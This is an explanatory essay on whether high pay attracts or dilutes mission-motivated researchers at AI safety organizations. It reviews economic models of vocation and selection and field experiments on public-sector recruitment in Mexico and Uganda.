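# Do high salaries attract or dilute mission-motivated researchers?

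## Why pay is disputed in mission-driven research

AI safety research aims to reduce the risk of serious harm from advanced AI systems, whether from misuse or from systems acting in ways their developers did not intend. Some of it is technical, such as testing whether a model's safeguards hold up under attack, and some concerns policy and law. Nonprofits and academic groups do some of this work, as do government institutes, which test models and advise officials. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, run safety teams alongside their commercial business. The term "safety organization" covers nonprofits, academic groups and government institutes whose main purpose is to reduce risks from AI, but not frontier labs.

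Pay differs several-fold across these employers. The Alan Turing Institute (2026), a British research institute, advertised research associate posts at £45,505 to £51,465 a year. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* advert, for a UK government team, puts most offers between £65,000 and £145,000. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* advert, for a safety post at a frontier lab, lists $350,000 to $500,000 plus equity. But METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, also offers base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", according to its *Careers* page.

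Safety organizations recruit from the same people as the labs, so each has to decide how much of the pay gap to close. Those who favour higher pay argue that it attracts more capable people, including committed ones who have families to support or far better offers elsewhere. They think that accepting a modest salary mostly shows that a person can afford to, and that recruiters do better to test for commitment directly. Those who favour moderate pay argue that a high salary attracts careerists, meaning people who take a mission-driven job mainly for pay, status or advancement, and that interviews cannot reliably distinguish them from committed applicants. They also argue that, over time, such hires change what an organization works on and whom it recruits next.

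### Why motivation might matter more for researchers

A bookkeeper who cares little about a charity's purpose can still keep its accounts correctly, because the charity can specify the task and check the result. But a researcher sets much of the task herself. The AI Security Institute expects its research scientists to lead by "picking the questions, designing the experiments, and owning the conclusions". Someone with only a mild interest in reducing risk could do all of that honestly and still drift towards questions that are intellectually satisfying or would impress a future employer.

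Managers could correct the drift if it showed up in the results, but research output is hard to judge. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), an essay from a group that tracks AI progress, states that its author knows of no good way to quantify a researcher's quality. Existing tests set small, isolated tasks, while a real project can involve millions of lines of code, vague measures of success and a good deal of coordination. Safety work is even harder to judge because success often means that a harm never happens, and an organization cannot easily count such harms.

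Researchers also help choose their colleagues. Candidates at the AI Security Institute typically talk to a cross-section of the team, including non-technical staff, before they meet senior leaders. METR often brings candidates in for a paid work trial of about two days. If interviewers tend to favour people who resemble them, a few hires with other priorities could lead to more hires like them, especially in an organization of 20 people.

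These features of the work also make ability more valuable. A devoted researcher with poor judgement also picks bad questions, which her managers struggle to notice, and she sits on interview panels. An employer that gave up a lot of skill for a little more commitment could easily end up worse off, so the size of any trade-off between the two matters as much as its existence.

### Three claims about what pay changes

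Mission motivation is the value a person places on a job's purpose, apart from pay and career benefits. It differs from being prosocial, which means being willing to give something up to benefit others. A generous person may have no interest in AI, for example. A candidate weighs the job's purpose and pay against her outside option, the best job she could have instead. The pay discount is the gap between what a mission-driven employer pays her and what she could earn elsewhere.

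Economists usually measure an outside option by its pay, but in AI, pay is only loosely linked to ability. Epoch AI argues that small differences in ability can produce enormous differences in salary when one person's work reaches a huge market and several slightly weaker people cannot replace one stronger one. It gives the example of a lab that can run ten large experiments at a time. A star researcher learns something useful from three of them and a very good researcher from two, and hiring more very good researchers only yields the same two insights. If perhaps a billion people use the resulting product, the third insight can justify a very large salary. A researcher whose outside offer is ten times another's therefore need not be ten times as good, and a safety organization that loses her may lose less ability than the salaries suggest.

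The higher-paying employer can also have a mission. Anthropic asks candidates for its safety post to "care about the impacts of AI", much as the AI Security Institute asks for "a sense of mission". Someone who turns down such a lab for a nonprofit may accept less money because she wants independence or because she disagrees with the lab about which work helps, so the pay cut alone does not show why she chose the nonprofit.

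With these terms in hand, it is possible to pull apart three claims that the dispute tends to run together:

1. Pay changes who applies. The applicant pool is everyone who applies for a job, as distinct from those who get it.
2. Pay changes who gets the job. This depends on the pool, on who accepts an offer, and on screening, the employer's attempt to tell able or motivated applicants from others by tests, interviews, references or trial work.
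3. Pay changes how people behave once they are in the job. The version that worries critics of high pay is crowding out, a fall in a person's own motivation caused by a payment or reward.

A selection effect is a change in who applies or who gets the job, not in how the same people act. Economists who study government make a similar distinction. EDI's *State of Science State Capacity* (2018), a set of slides from a research programme on institutions in developing countries, models a state's output as depending partly on its effective labour. The state can increase effective labour by finding better people, which the slides call selection, or by having more people or getting more work out of each, which they class as incentives.

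An invented example shows how one of the three claims can be true while the other two are false. A nonprofit with one vacancy considers raising the salary from $120,000 to $240,000. At the old salary 20 people apply, 15 of whom care strongly about the mission. At the new salary 60 apply, and 20 of them care strongly. The raise changes who applies, since the committed share falls from three quarters to one third. But suppose the interviewers would pick the same woman from either pool, and she would work the same way at either salary. Then the raise changes neither who is hired nor how she works.

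Suppose instead that the advert leaves out the salary, so the same 20 people apply whatever the nonprofit plans to pay. The interviewers' favourite has a $200,000 offer from a company. She would decline the job at $120,000 but accept it at $240,000, so pay changes only who gets the job. Or suppose the nonprofit hires nobody and raises its current staff's pay. A researcher who used to work some weekends because she believed in the project begins to ask what her contract requires. Here only the third claim is true, because pay has changed only her attitude to the work.

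People can also disagree about the same applicant pool in the first case because the committed share fell while the number of committed applicants rose from 15 to 20. If the nonprofit picked at random, its chance of a committed hire would drop from 75% to 33%. If it could recognize commitment perfectly, it would have five more committed candidates to choose from. If its interviewers recognized every committed applicant but also mistook one in four of the others for committed, then chose at random among those they believed, the chance would fall from about 92% to 67%. Much of the disagreement over who applies is therefore about how well screening works.

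A study must be designed carefully to keep the claims separate. In *Strengthening State Capabilities*, Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013) could distinguish pay's effect on applying from its effect on accepting because they randomized the salaries announced across recruitment sites in Mexico and then randomized the job offers. Comparing staff at two existing organizations that pay differently cannot separate the claims in this way. If the better-paid staff seem less committed, they may have arrived that way or become so, and the organizations probably differ in much besides pay.

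High pay can also change employees' behaviour without crowding out their motivation. *Offering higher salaries than social-sector peers*, a short and admittedly anecdotal post about GiveWell, a charity evaluator, describes "job lock", in which employees who earn more than they could at other charities may stay even when they think they could do more good elsewhere. They may care about the mission as much as ever, but leaving would mean taking a pay cut.

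### How to measure motivation

Nobody can observe mission motivation directly, so every study of pay and commitment relies on a stand-in. The common ones are questionnaires, donation games, past conduct and job performance.

The standard questionnaire score in research on public employees is public service motivation (PSM), which combines a person's answers about attraction to public service, compassion, civic duty and related attitudes. *A Systematic Review of Experimental Approaches on Public Service Motivation* traces the concept to a 1990 essay by Perry and Wise, who defined it as a predisposition to respond to motives rooted mainly in public institutions. Questionnaires are cheap and allow comparison across jobs and countries, but they are prone to social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good.

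Kim and Kim (2016), in *Social Desirability Bias in Measuring Public Service Motivation*, looked for this bias in Korea with a list experiment and found evidence of inflated answers. In a list experiment, half the respondents see a list of harmless statements, and the other half see the same list plus one sensitive statement, such as that serving the public matters more to them than their own success. Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody has to reveal a view on the sensitive one. If the two groups average 2.1 and 2.7, for example, about 60% agree with the added statement. If 80% say they agree when an interviewer asks directly, the other 20 points are probably exaggeration. *National Culture and Social Desirability Bias in Measuring Public Service Motivation*, which applied the method in four countries, raises a second worry, about the conclusions researchers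 draw from the scores. A person who exaggerates her sense of duty may well exaggerate her diligence too, and the two answers will then correlate even if the underlying traits do not.

The *Systematic Review* recommends experimental question formats, such as list experiments, as an easy remedy. They are more useful to researchers than to recruiters, because a list experiment gives an average for a group but no scores for individual applicants.

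If applicants at both salaries overstate their motivation equally, a study can still compare them. But a better-paid job gives people more reason to seem devoted, so the two groups could score equally on a questionnaire even if applicants for the better-paid job were less motivated. This risk is greatest when the questionnaire is part of the selection process, as it was for Dal Bó and colleagues, whose exams covered motivation as well as intellectual ability and personality.

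In games played with real money, it costs players money to look generous. In the dictator game, described in LSE's *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab*, one player divides £10 between herself and a second player, who has no say in the split. In a donation game, a charity replaces the second player. But people may not behave the same way outside these games. In *On the external validity of social preference games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019) compared participants' choices across a variety of games with the same people's behaviour in several field situations and their reports of past behaviour. The games explained both poorly.

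That result counts against abstract games in particular. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025) link the concern to the games' artificial setting, and Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, found that a game predicts field behaviour much better when it includes contextual elements from the field. A game in which applicants can give to a cause close to the job is therefore probably more informative than one with an anonymous partner. Even so, £10 is a small stake for someone who may have to choose between salaries that differ by hundreds of thousands of dollars.

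Looking at past conduct avoids the artificial setting. An employer can ask whether a candidate has volunteered, given money away, worked on the problem before being paid to, or left a better-paid job for it. Such a record is harder to fake than an answer on a form, but it also depends on means. A candidate with children, debts or a partner who cannot work may have had neither the free time nor the savings, and a recent graduate has had little time to build a record. The measure also becomes less reliable as employers come to rely on it, because ambitious applicants will volunteer to improve their chances.

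Performance is the measure closest to what the employer ultimately wants to know. A health service, for example, can count its workers' home visits and track whether patients recover. But performance depends on ability as well as motivation, so a gifted person who doesn't care about the cause may outperform a devoted but less able colleague. To infer motivation from performance, a study has to compare people of equal ability or follow the same person before and after a pay change. Both are feasible where ability tests exist and output can be measured weekly. In AI safety research, however, a project may take a year or more, and colleagues may still disagree about its value when it is finished.

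## What economic theory predicts about who applies

An employer that cannot observe motivation may still learn something about it from who is willing to work for a given salary. Someone who takes a job at half her market pay presumably has another reason to want it. Economists have built several models on this idea, mostly about nurses and civil servants, but their predictions differ on how higher pay changes the applicant pool. The models also make different assumptions about how ability relates to motivation, what a motivated person could find in other jobs, and how much the employer can observe.

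### A simple model of applying

Dal Bó and colleagues developed a model to guide their experiment in Mexico. Each person in it has an outside option, v, which also stands for her ability, and a mission motivation, p, in money terms. In simplified form, she applies for a job that pays w if

w + p ≥ v

This makes p the largest pay discount she will accept. A researcher who could earn $250,000 elsewhere and values the purpose at $100,000 a year will apply for any job that pays at least $150,000.

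Their Proposition 1 shows that raising the wage, w, enlarges the applicant pool and raises its average ability. Average motivation falls if ability and motivation are independent, meaning that a person's market pay doesn't help predict her motivation, but it rises if the two are positively correlated strongly enough.

Suppose 600 people might apply for a research job, and their motivation is independent of what they could earn elsewhere. They could earn $150,000, $250,000 or $350,000 elsewhere, and the job's purpose is worth either nothing or $100,000 to them, with 100 people in each of the six combinations. At a salary of $150,000, the applicants are the 100 unmotivated people who could earn $150,000 elsewhere and the 200 motivated people who could earn $150,000 or $250,000.

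| Salary | Applicants | Share motivated | Average outside option | Share motivated among applicants with the best outside options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 300 | 67% | $183,000 | 100% |
| $250,000 | 500 | 60% | $230,000 | 100% |
| $350,000 | 600 | 50% | $250,000 | 50% |

As Proposition 1 predicts, each raise increases the average ability of applicants and reduces the share who are motivated. The last column shows that low pay selects for motivation most strongly among the ablest people, because they give up the most by applying. Among people who could earn only $150,000 elsewhere, half are motivated at every salary in the table, since none of them gives anything up. The effect also disappears for the ablest people once the salary matches what they could earn elsewhere.

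An employer could therefore be right to raise the salary from $150,000 to $250,000 but wrong to raise it again to $350,000. The first raise brings in another 100 motivated people, all of whom could earn $350,000 elsewhere, and 100 unmotivated people of middling ability. The second brings in another 100 very able people, none of them motivated.

In the full model's second stage, each person's outside option changes by a random amount between applying and receiving an offer, for example because another employer offers her a job, so some applicants decline. A higher salary makes everyone who would have applied anyway more likely to accept. But the people whom the higher salary brings in have better alternatives, so they are more likely to decline. The share of offers accepted can therefore go up or down when pay rises.

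All of this treats market pay as a measure of ability, although the two are only loosely linked in AI.

### When abler people are also more motivated

The assumption that ability and motivation are independent may not hold. Someone who has spent ten years on a problem may have become both more skilled and more attached to solving it. Suppose instead that there are three groups of equal size. The least able group could earn $150,000 elsewhere and places no value on the job's purpose. The middle group could earn $250,000 and values the purpose at $50,000, and the most able group could earn $350,000 and values it at $90,000.

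The lowest salary that each group will accept is v minus p, which is $150,000, $200,000 and $260,000 respectively. At a salary of $150,000, only the unmotivated group applies, so average motivation is zero. At $200,000, the middle group also applies and average motivation rises to $25,000. At $260,000, everyone applies and average motivation reaches about $47,000, while the average outside option has risen from $150,000 to $250,000. In this example, a low salary keeps out the people the employer most wants, because their extra motivation is not enough to offset their better outside options.

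The example depends on v rising more than one for one with p. From one group to the next, the outside option rises by $100,000, but the value of the purpose rises by only $50,000 or $40,000. If the three groups instead valued the purpose at nothing, $150,000 and $300,000, their lowest acceptable salaries would be $150,000, $100,000 and $50,000. The most able and most motivated people would then apply at the lowest salary, and each raise would bring in less able and less motivated people.

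Dal Bó and colleagues assume that this reversal does not happen, and their prediction that higher pay raises average ability depends on this and their other assumptions. They present the correlated case as a contrast to help interpret their data, not as a general description of workers. We cannot tell from theory alone which case fits a given profession, which is why the experiments in Mexico and Zambia are useful.

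### Why a badly paid nurse might be a good nurse

The clearest argument for low pay comes from *The Economics of Vocation* (Heyes, 2003), a paper about British nurses. Heyes asks why a health service that is short of nurses might hesitate to raise their wages. He defines a person with a vocation as someone who likes the work or feels a need to do it, and who does it better than any contract could require. A hospital can require a nurse to give a certain number of injections, but not to give them with "tender loving care". A school can require a teacher to deliver lectures, but not to stop and talk to students in the corridor.

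In his model a nurse without a vocation provides only the quality that the contract can enforce, while a nurse with one provides more and also gets a personal benefit from the work, worth p. Both kinds of people have outside options that vary in the same way. Someone without a vocation applies if the wage exceeds her outside option, and someone with one applies if the wage plus p exceeds it. Let π be the share of the population with a vocation and F(x) the share of people whose outside option pays less than x. The share of applicants with a vocation is then

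πF(w + p) / [πF(w + p) + (1 − π)F(w)]

Heyes shows that this share falls as the wage rises if the distribution of outside options is log-concave. Many standard distributions are log-concave, including the normal (bell curve) and the uniform.

Most economists expect a higher wage to attract better workers because better workers can command more elsewhere. In Heyes's model, however, the people who provide the best care are willing to accept the lowest pay, so a raise lowers the average quality of care as well as increasing the payroll. The argument applies at least as well to research, which is even harder to specify in a contract.

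How much a raise lowers the share of applicants with a vocation depends on how much they value the vocation compared with the wage. Suppose there are 1,000 people with outside options spread evenly between zero and $100,000 a year, and 300 of them have a vocation they value at $20,000 a year. At a wage of $30,000, 150 people with a vocation and 210 without one apply, so the share is 42%. Doubling the wage to $60,000 brings 240 and 420 applicants, and the share falls only to 36%. If they valued the vocation at $60,000, the same raise would reduce the share from 56% to 42%. In both cases the number of applicants with a vocation rises, so an employer that screens well might still prefer the higher wage.

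Heyes also suggests a cheaper way to attract nurses with a vocation, which is to give them more time with patients. He assumes that these nurses enjoy only their time with patients, not the administration, so this change makes the job more attractive to them but not to anyone else. He concludes that nurses should earn less and spend more time with patients than would seem best if these effects were ignored. A research organization could similarly offer freedom to choose projects or relief from fundraising, which would appeal most to people who care about the work.

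Dal Bó and colleagues trace the worry that higher pay weakens motivation to Handy and Katz (1998), Francois (2000), Delfgaauw and Dur (2007) and Prendergast (2007). Handy and Katz show how nonprofits may keep out unmotivated managers by paying less than companies do, according to *Human Health Care and Selection Effects* (Barigozzi and Turati, 2012). Delfgaauw and Dur model a firm that has a vacancy and cannot observe how motivated each worker is. In their model, a worker's outside option is unrelated to her ability, so the model cannot show whether low pay would also drive away the most capable people.

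Heyes points out that everyone in Francois's model is identical, so pay cannot change which kind of person applies. The model's workers care about the level of service people receive, not who provides it. Heyes thinks this is a poor description of a vocation. He argues that someone who cared only about results would be as happy to work as a merchant banker and pay someone else to teach disabled children as to teach them herself, if the money could be passed on efficiently.

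That difference makes low pay a less reliable filter for commitment to a cause. A person who loves the work will accept less money to do it herself, but a person who cares only about the outcome will accept less only if she expects her work to achieve more than her donations could. A low salary may therefore favour researchers who find the problems absorbing over those who most want them solved. Love of the work could lead a researcher to choose intellectually satisfying questions over useful ones.

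### Replies to the nursing argument

Nelson and Folbre (2006), in *Why a well-paid nurse is a better nurse*, object that a vocation does not guarantee skill, and that good nursing depends heavily on clinical and technical knowledge. They add that some caring nurses need a well-paid job to support their families, and that the argument for low pay, taken to its extreme, implies that hospitals should rely on volunteers.

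The volunteer objection is a little unfair. In Heyes's model the hospital needs enough nurses as well as good ones, and at a very low wage hardly anyone applies. He also accepts that a health service can pay more to attract more nurses, as long as it takes the cost into account. The objection about families is stronger, but it changes his result only if caring people need more money than others. If caring and uncaring people have similar family costs, a raise attracts parents of both kinds, and the caring share can still fall.

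Nelson and Folbre also argue that a raise can strengthen nurses' motivation when they see it as recognition. Fedele (2015), in *Well-Paid Nurses are Good Nurses*, points out that this concerns nurses who already have the job. Heyes's argument is about who enters the profession. Both could be right, in which case a raise would encourage current staff while attracting less motivated recruits.

Barigozzi and Turati addressed the objection about skill by adding ability to Heyes's model. They start with four types of people, combining high or low ability with high or low motivation, and ask in what order these types enter the job as pay rises. The order depends on whether people differ more in their outside options or in their motivation.

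Suppose, using invented numbers, that applicants come from four equal groups, divided by ability and motivation. Less able people could earn $150,000 elsewhere and able people $250,000, but motivated people would accept $50,000 less to do this work. As the salary rises, the less able motivated people apply first, at $100,000, followed by the less able unmotivated people at $150,000, the able motivated people at $200,000 and the able unmotivated people at $250,000. The motivated share of applicants starts at 100%, falls to 50%, rises to 67%, then returns to 50%, while average ability never falls. So even when ability and motivation are independent, a raise can increase the motivated share if it attracts able motivated people without also attracting able unmotivated ones.

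Now suppose the motivated people value the purpose at $150,000. At a salary of $100,000 all of them apply, both able and less able, and their average outside option is $200,000. Raising the salary to $150,000 adds only the less able unmotivated people. The average outside option falls to about $183,000 and the motivated share falls from 100% to 67%, so the employer pays more for a pool that is less able and less motivated on average. This is the worst result for high pay in any of these models.

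Barigozzi and Turati expect that danger mainly in jobs where vocation matters a lot and skill matters less, such as nurse aide. They think higher pay could raise average ability among registered nurses, who need years of training, but that its effect on average vocation would remain uncertain. AI research probably resembles registered nursing more closely because researchers' outside options can differ by hundreds of thousands of dollars. Motivation would outweigh a gap that large only if it were worth a great deal to some researchers and very little to others.

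In a further reply, *Optimal wages in the market for nurses*, Taylor (2007) accepts the mechanism in Heyes's model but questions whether it justifies the wages that nurses get. By Barigozzi and Turati's account, Taylor showed within that model that a health service with a dominant position as an employer will underpay its nurses. The employer considers what a raise costs its own budget but not the nurses' gain, which is also part of overall welfare. Fedele reports that Taylor also found conditions under which higher pay improves overall welfare, even though it reduces average motivation.

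Fedele challenges an assumption that all the low-pay arguments share, that a motivated person loses the benefit of her motivation if she takes a different job. He distinguishes between enjoying a task for its own sake and valuing what an organization achieves. He argues that few people can enjoy changing the dressings on messy wounds, so most motivated nurses must value helping people in need. They could get the same satisfaction as social workers or addiction counsellors. If so, their motivation gives them no reason to accept lower pay as nurses.

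The change to the application rule is small. Write q for the value that a person places on the purpose of her best alternative job. She now applies if

w + p ≥ v + q

If q equals p, salary doesn't affect the share of applicants who are motivated. In the 600-person example, that share would be half at every salary, and low pay would only keep out able people. If q is greater than p, a low salary drives away motivated people first. Fedele finds that under his assumptions, high wages attract people who are both abler and more motivated.

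Fedele's evidence that nurses' motivation is of this kind is mixed. In a survey he cites of registered nurses in Estonia, the top two reasons for doing the job were that they enjoyed it very much and that they had fun doing it, while fit with their personal values came third. But the youngest nurses reported the closest match with their organizations' values, and Fedele relies on this because he is interested in future recruits.

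The objection may be stronger in AI safety than in nursing, since frontier labs run safety teams too. A researcher who values doing a nonprofit's work at $100,000 and a lab's safety work at $60,000 will accept at most $40,000 less pay to work at the nonprofit. One who thinks that labs make the danger worse may accept a very large pay cut, so low pay would partly select for people who distrust the labs.

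### Matching people to missions

People who care equally about a field can still disagree about what an organization in it should do. Besley and Ghatak (2004) build the model in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* around such disagreements. Doctors may have different views on how to treat patients, and teachers may prefer different curricula. In the model, each motivated worker values success more at an employer that shares her view of the mission.

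Effort in the model runs from 0 to 1 and equals the project's chance of success. Additional effort becomes progressively harder for the worker. The employer cannot observe effort, so it offers a bonus for success. The worker does best to choose effort equal to the bonus plus the value she places on success. If her outside option is poor, the employer does best to offer a bonus equal to half the amount by which it values success more than she does, or no bonus if she values success more.

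Suppose the employer values success at 0.6. A well-matched worker who values it at 0.3 gets a bonus of 0.15 and succeeds 45% of the time, while a poorly matched worker who values it at 0.1 gets a bonus of 0.25 and succeeds 35% of the time. Organizations that pay smaller bonuses therefore get more effort, because their workers are better matched. This selection effect is not evidence that bonuses discourage effort, since a larger bonus would make any one of these workers try harder.

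The results change when workers have good outside options, because the employer must then make the whole package, including satisfaction from the work, worth as much as the best alternative. Effort then depends only on the outside option, and each extra unit of motivation reduces the bonus by one unit. Where employers compete hard for staff, as they do in AI, a well-matched employee may therefore accept lower pay but not work harder than others. This suggests that an organization with a distinctive and clearly stated mission can pay somewhat less without losing the people who share it.

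Besley and Ghatak warn that matching also makes organizations conservative and makes it harder for them to change direction, because the staff joined for the old mission. That could matter in AI safety, where priorities shift quickly. Their model also assumes that everyone is equally able, so it can't show how much skill an employer should give up for a better match. It concerns bonuses for success, so it bears only indirectly on salary levels.

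### What the employer can see

The most pessimistic predictions about high pay come from models in which the employer cannot screen applicants. Heyes mentions interviews and psychometric tests but sets them aside, so the nurses the hospital hires are as likely to have a vocation as those who apply. He concedes that raising pay becomes easier once an employer can observe vocation or write the quality of care into a contract. In Barigozzi and Turati's model, the employer also offers everyone the same wage and hires whoever accepts it.

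Dal Bó and colleagues make what they call an important assumption, that every applicant has the same chance of an offer, whatever her ability or motivation. If people expect their chances to depend on their traits, the weakest and strongest candidates can end up applying while those in between stay away. Dal Bó and colleagues identify conditions under which their main results still hold in that case. Besley and Ghatak instead assume that employers see each worker's type perfectly, so nobody can pretend to share a mission.

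Real recruitment lies somewhere in between. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) offers a framework for it, developed for a study of health workers in Zambia. A selection panel sees each applicant's ability and prosociality with some error, and favours people who seem to have more of either. Applying takes effort, so people with little chance of selection stay away. When the material rewards improve, more people of high ability apply, which lowers everyone else's chances and may discourage weaker candidates. The pool can therefore shrink as the rewards improve, which cannot happen when every applicant's chance of selection is fixed.

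The framework's main result is that the most able applicant is also the most prosocial, even if the two traits are unrelated in the population, because someone with excellent alternatives applies only if she is very prosocial. A panel that picks the most able applicants will therefore get prosocial ones too, and better rewards will bring it more able people without making its hires less prosocial. A panel that picked at random could well hire less prosocial people when rewards improved. The effect of pay on who is hired therefore depends on how well the employer can recognize ability, even if it cannot recognize motivation at all.

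The 600-person example shows both the appeal and the limit of this result. Suppose the employer can tell which applicants have the best outside options, but not which ones are motivated. At $150,000, it hires a motivated person who could earn $250,000 elsewhere. At $250,000, it hires a motivated person who could earn $350,000. At $350,000, it hires someone no abler, who has only an even chance of being motivated. The best of the three salaries is therefore $250,000, because it attracts the ablest motivated people but is too low to attract the ablest unmotivated people.

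In the framework of Ashraf and colleagues, by contrast, the ablest applicants always have a better option to give up. That is probably still true at a nonprofit that raises its salaries from $120,000 to $240,000, because its strongest candidates could earn much more at a frontier lab. If an organization matches lab salaries, those candidates give up little except the equity that labs also offer, so the organization must rely more on its own screening for motivation.

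The material reward in the framework includes both the starting wage and all the later earnings that the job leads to. A careerist who expects two years at a respected nonprofit to get her a lab job may gladly accept a large pay cut, so a low salary does little to keep her out.

Motivation also varies in strength. Suppose the example also includes 100 people who could earn $350,000 elsewhere and who value the purpose at $50,000. They would apply at $300,000 but not at $250,000, while equally able people who do not care about the purpose would not apply at either salary. Raising the salary to $300,000 therefore increases the number of the ablest applicants from 100 to 200 but lowers their average motivation from $100,000 to $75,000. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much better a researcher becomes when she cares intensely instead of moderately, and none of these models quantifies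 this.

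## Field experiments that varied what job adverts offered

In theory, the effect of higher pay depends on how ability and motivation are related among the people who might apply, and on how well the employer chooses between them. Experiments can measure this effect for particular jobs. In Mexico, Uganda and Zambia, economists worked with employers who randomly varied the description of the same job from place to place.

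The results seem to conflict. In Mexico, a higher salary attracted applicants who were more able and scored slightly higher on motivation. In Uganda, when leaflets suggested higher earnings, they attracted people who were less committed and discouraged some of the most committed. In Zambia, posters that stressed career prospects attracted applicants who were more able but perhaps less committed on average. However, the people hired were just as committed as other recruits and did much more work.

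### A higher salary in Mexico

In 2011 the Mexican government set out to hire 350 community development agents for some of the country's poorest and most violent municipalities. Each agent would find out which public services a community lacked and report to the federal government. The programme advertised through schools in 106 localities. The advertised salary was 5,000 pesos a month (about $500 at the time) in 65 localities picked at random, and 3,750 pesos in the other 41.

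The printed advert did not mention pay. Telephone operators told callers the salary only after registering them. Callers had to sit the entrance exam where they had seen the advert, so they could not switch to a place offering the higher salary. In all, 2,254 people took the three-hour exam, which included a reasoning test, a personality questionnaire and the standard questionnaire on public service motivation (PSM).

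The table gives the main results from Dal Bó and colleagues. The standard error shows how precise each estimate is. A difference of less than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

| Measure | Lower-salary sites | Difference at higher-salary sites | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants per site | 18.1 | +4.7 | 4.4 |
| Monthly pay in previous job (pesos) | 3,480 | +819 | 175 |
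| Reasoning test (out of 12) | 8.5 | +0.51 | 0.22 |
| PSM index | 0 | +0.092 | 0.046 |
| Did charity work in the past year | 60.5% | −9.6 points | 4.1 |
| Volunteered in the past year | 71.0% | −0.6 points | 2.7 |
| Gift to a stranger in an imaginary game (out of 50 pesos) | 23.5 | +0.04 | 0.29 |
| Would give up money to punish a stingy offer | 50.8% | +7.5 points | 2.3 |
| Took the job if selected | 42.9% | +15.1 points | 5.4 |

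There is strong evidence that higher salaries attracted more able applicants. Applicants at the higher-salary sites had earned 22% more in their previous jobs, according to Dal Bó and colleagues, and scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the reasoning test. They were also more conscientious and less anxious. The higher-salary sites drew an average of 5.9 applicants each who had earned over 5,500 pesos a month, compared with 2.9 at the lower-salary sites.

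It is less clear whether the higher salary attracted more applicants overall. The estimated increase is 26%, but the data are consistent with anything from four fewer applicants per site to thirteen more. Fewer people with low test scores applied at the higher salary, and Dal Bó and colleagues suggest they may have expected tougher competition.

The evidence on motivation is weaker than summaries of the study usually imply. The PSM index, an average of six parts of the questionnaire, rose by 0.092. This is about an eighth of the index's standard deviation and only just distinguishable from zero. The share of applicants who had recently done charity work fell by almost ten percentage points. When Dal Bó and colleagues adjust for the number of outcomes tested, the evidence for this fall is slightly stronger than for the rise in PSM. Volunteering and hypothetical gifts barely changed. Applicants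 were more willing to punish a stingy offer, but that could reflect pride as much as public spirit.

Exaggeration probably doesn't explain the PSM result. Applicants were not told whether their questionnaire answers would count, and the answers did not affect who got an offer. The programme excluded the 379 people who scored below 7 on the reasoning test, then drew names at random from groups defined by region, salary and test score.

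Dal Bó and colleagues think that abler people in these regions also tend to be more motivated, so a salary that attracts abler people also attracts more motivated ones. They point out that the higher salary might still have reduced motivation among people of equal ability. Average motivation could rise anyway if the salary attracted enough abler people. This experiment cannot isolate the effect among equally able candidates, which matters most to an employer that already selects carefully for ability.

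#### Filling the posts

The programme tried to contact the people it had selected three or four weeks after the exam. At the lower salary 42.9% took the job, compared with about 58% at the higher one. The share who refused outright was nearly the same at both salaries. The main difference was that the share of people the programme could not reach was 13.5 percentage points lower at the higher salary. Some of the people it could not reach had probably found other work or lost interest.

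Higher pay mattered most when the post was unattractive. Among people the programme reached, about 80% accepted a post less than 100 kilometres from home at either salary. When the post was more than 200 kilometres away, acceptance fell to 25% at the lower salary but stayed near 80% at the higher one.

Dal Bó and colleagues use these figures to calculate a labour supply elasticity, the percentage rise in the number of people an employer can recruit when it raises pay by one per cent. Suppose 100 people apply at the lower salary and 126 at the higher one, and the employer offers all of them a job. About 43% accept at the lower salary and 58% at the higher, which gives about 43 and 73 recruits. That is about 70% more recruits for 33% more pay, an elasticity of about 2.15.

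This elasticity estimate depends on the rise in applications, which is uncertain. If applications did not rise, it would be only 1.07. The estimate also applies to a single employer raising its pay unexpectedly, and Dal Bó and colleagues warn that it may fall once competitors respond. The earlier studies they review, which did not randomize pay, mostly put the elasticity between 0.1 and 3.9, including 1.4 for Norwegian teachers and 3.86 for nurses at individual hospitals.

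The experiment did not measure job performance. Dal Bó and colleagues say that applicants who appear more able would not necessarily do better work in a programme like this one.

### When higher earnings make a job look less useful

In a simple model of job applications, a person knows how much she values a job's purpose, and higher pay makes the job more attractive to everyone. But if she knows little about the employer, she may use the pay to guess what the work is like, so higher pay can lower the value she places on the job's purpose.

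Suppose a woman could earn 100 elsewhere. At a wage of 60, she expects to spend most of her time helping people, which she values at 50, so the job is worth 110 to her and she applies. At a wage of 80, she suspects that the job is mostly about sales and values its purpose at only 15, so the job is worth 95 to her and she doesn't apply. Someone who doesn't care about the purpose and could earn 70 elsewhere applies at 80 but not at 60. The raise has replaced a committed applicant with an uncommitted one, which is worse than just adding uncommitted applicants.

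Deserranno (2015), in *Essays in Development Economics*, tested this idea in rural Uganda with BRAC, a large charity that was recruiting community health promoters. Promoters visit households in their own villages, teach people about health, and check on pregnant women and new mothers. BRAC pays them no salary, but they earn a margin on goods they sell, such as soap, salt and cooking oil. They typically work about 15 hours a week.

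Promoters' earnings varied widely, so BRAC could truthfully advertise the same job in three ways. Each potential applicant saw one of three leaflets, which said that promoters earn "at least" 7,000 Ugandan shillings a month, an "average" of 30,000, or "up to" 200,000. The tasks and terms of payment were the same in every case. The women in the study earned an average of 175,000 shillings a month from their main work.

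#### What women thought of the job

Deserranno ran two separate experiments because asking people what they think of a job could itself affect whether they apply. In the information experiment, 6,844 women in 231 villages each saw one of the leaflets, chosen at random. Half then estimated promoters' earnings by spreading 24 beans over cards showing different amounts, while the other half answered questions about the nature of the work.

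Women who saw the high-pay leaflet expected hourly earnings 30% higher than women who saw the low-pay leaflet did. They were also 17% more likely to think that promoters do the job to earn money rather than to improve health in the village, and they expected promoters to spend a larger share of their time selling. The leaflets didn't change how many hours women expected promoters to work, how difficult they thought the job was, or how well they thought they would do it.

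The medium-pay leaflet raised expected hourly earnings by only 8% and did not make the job look less useful to the community.

#### Who applied and who got the job

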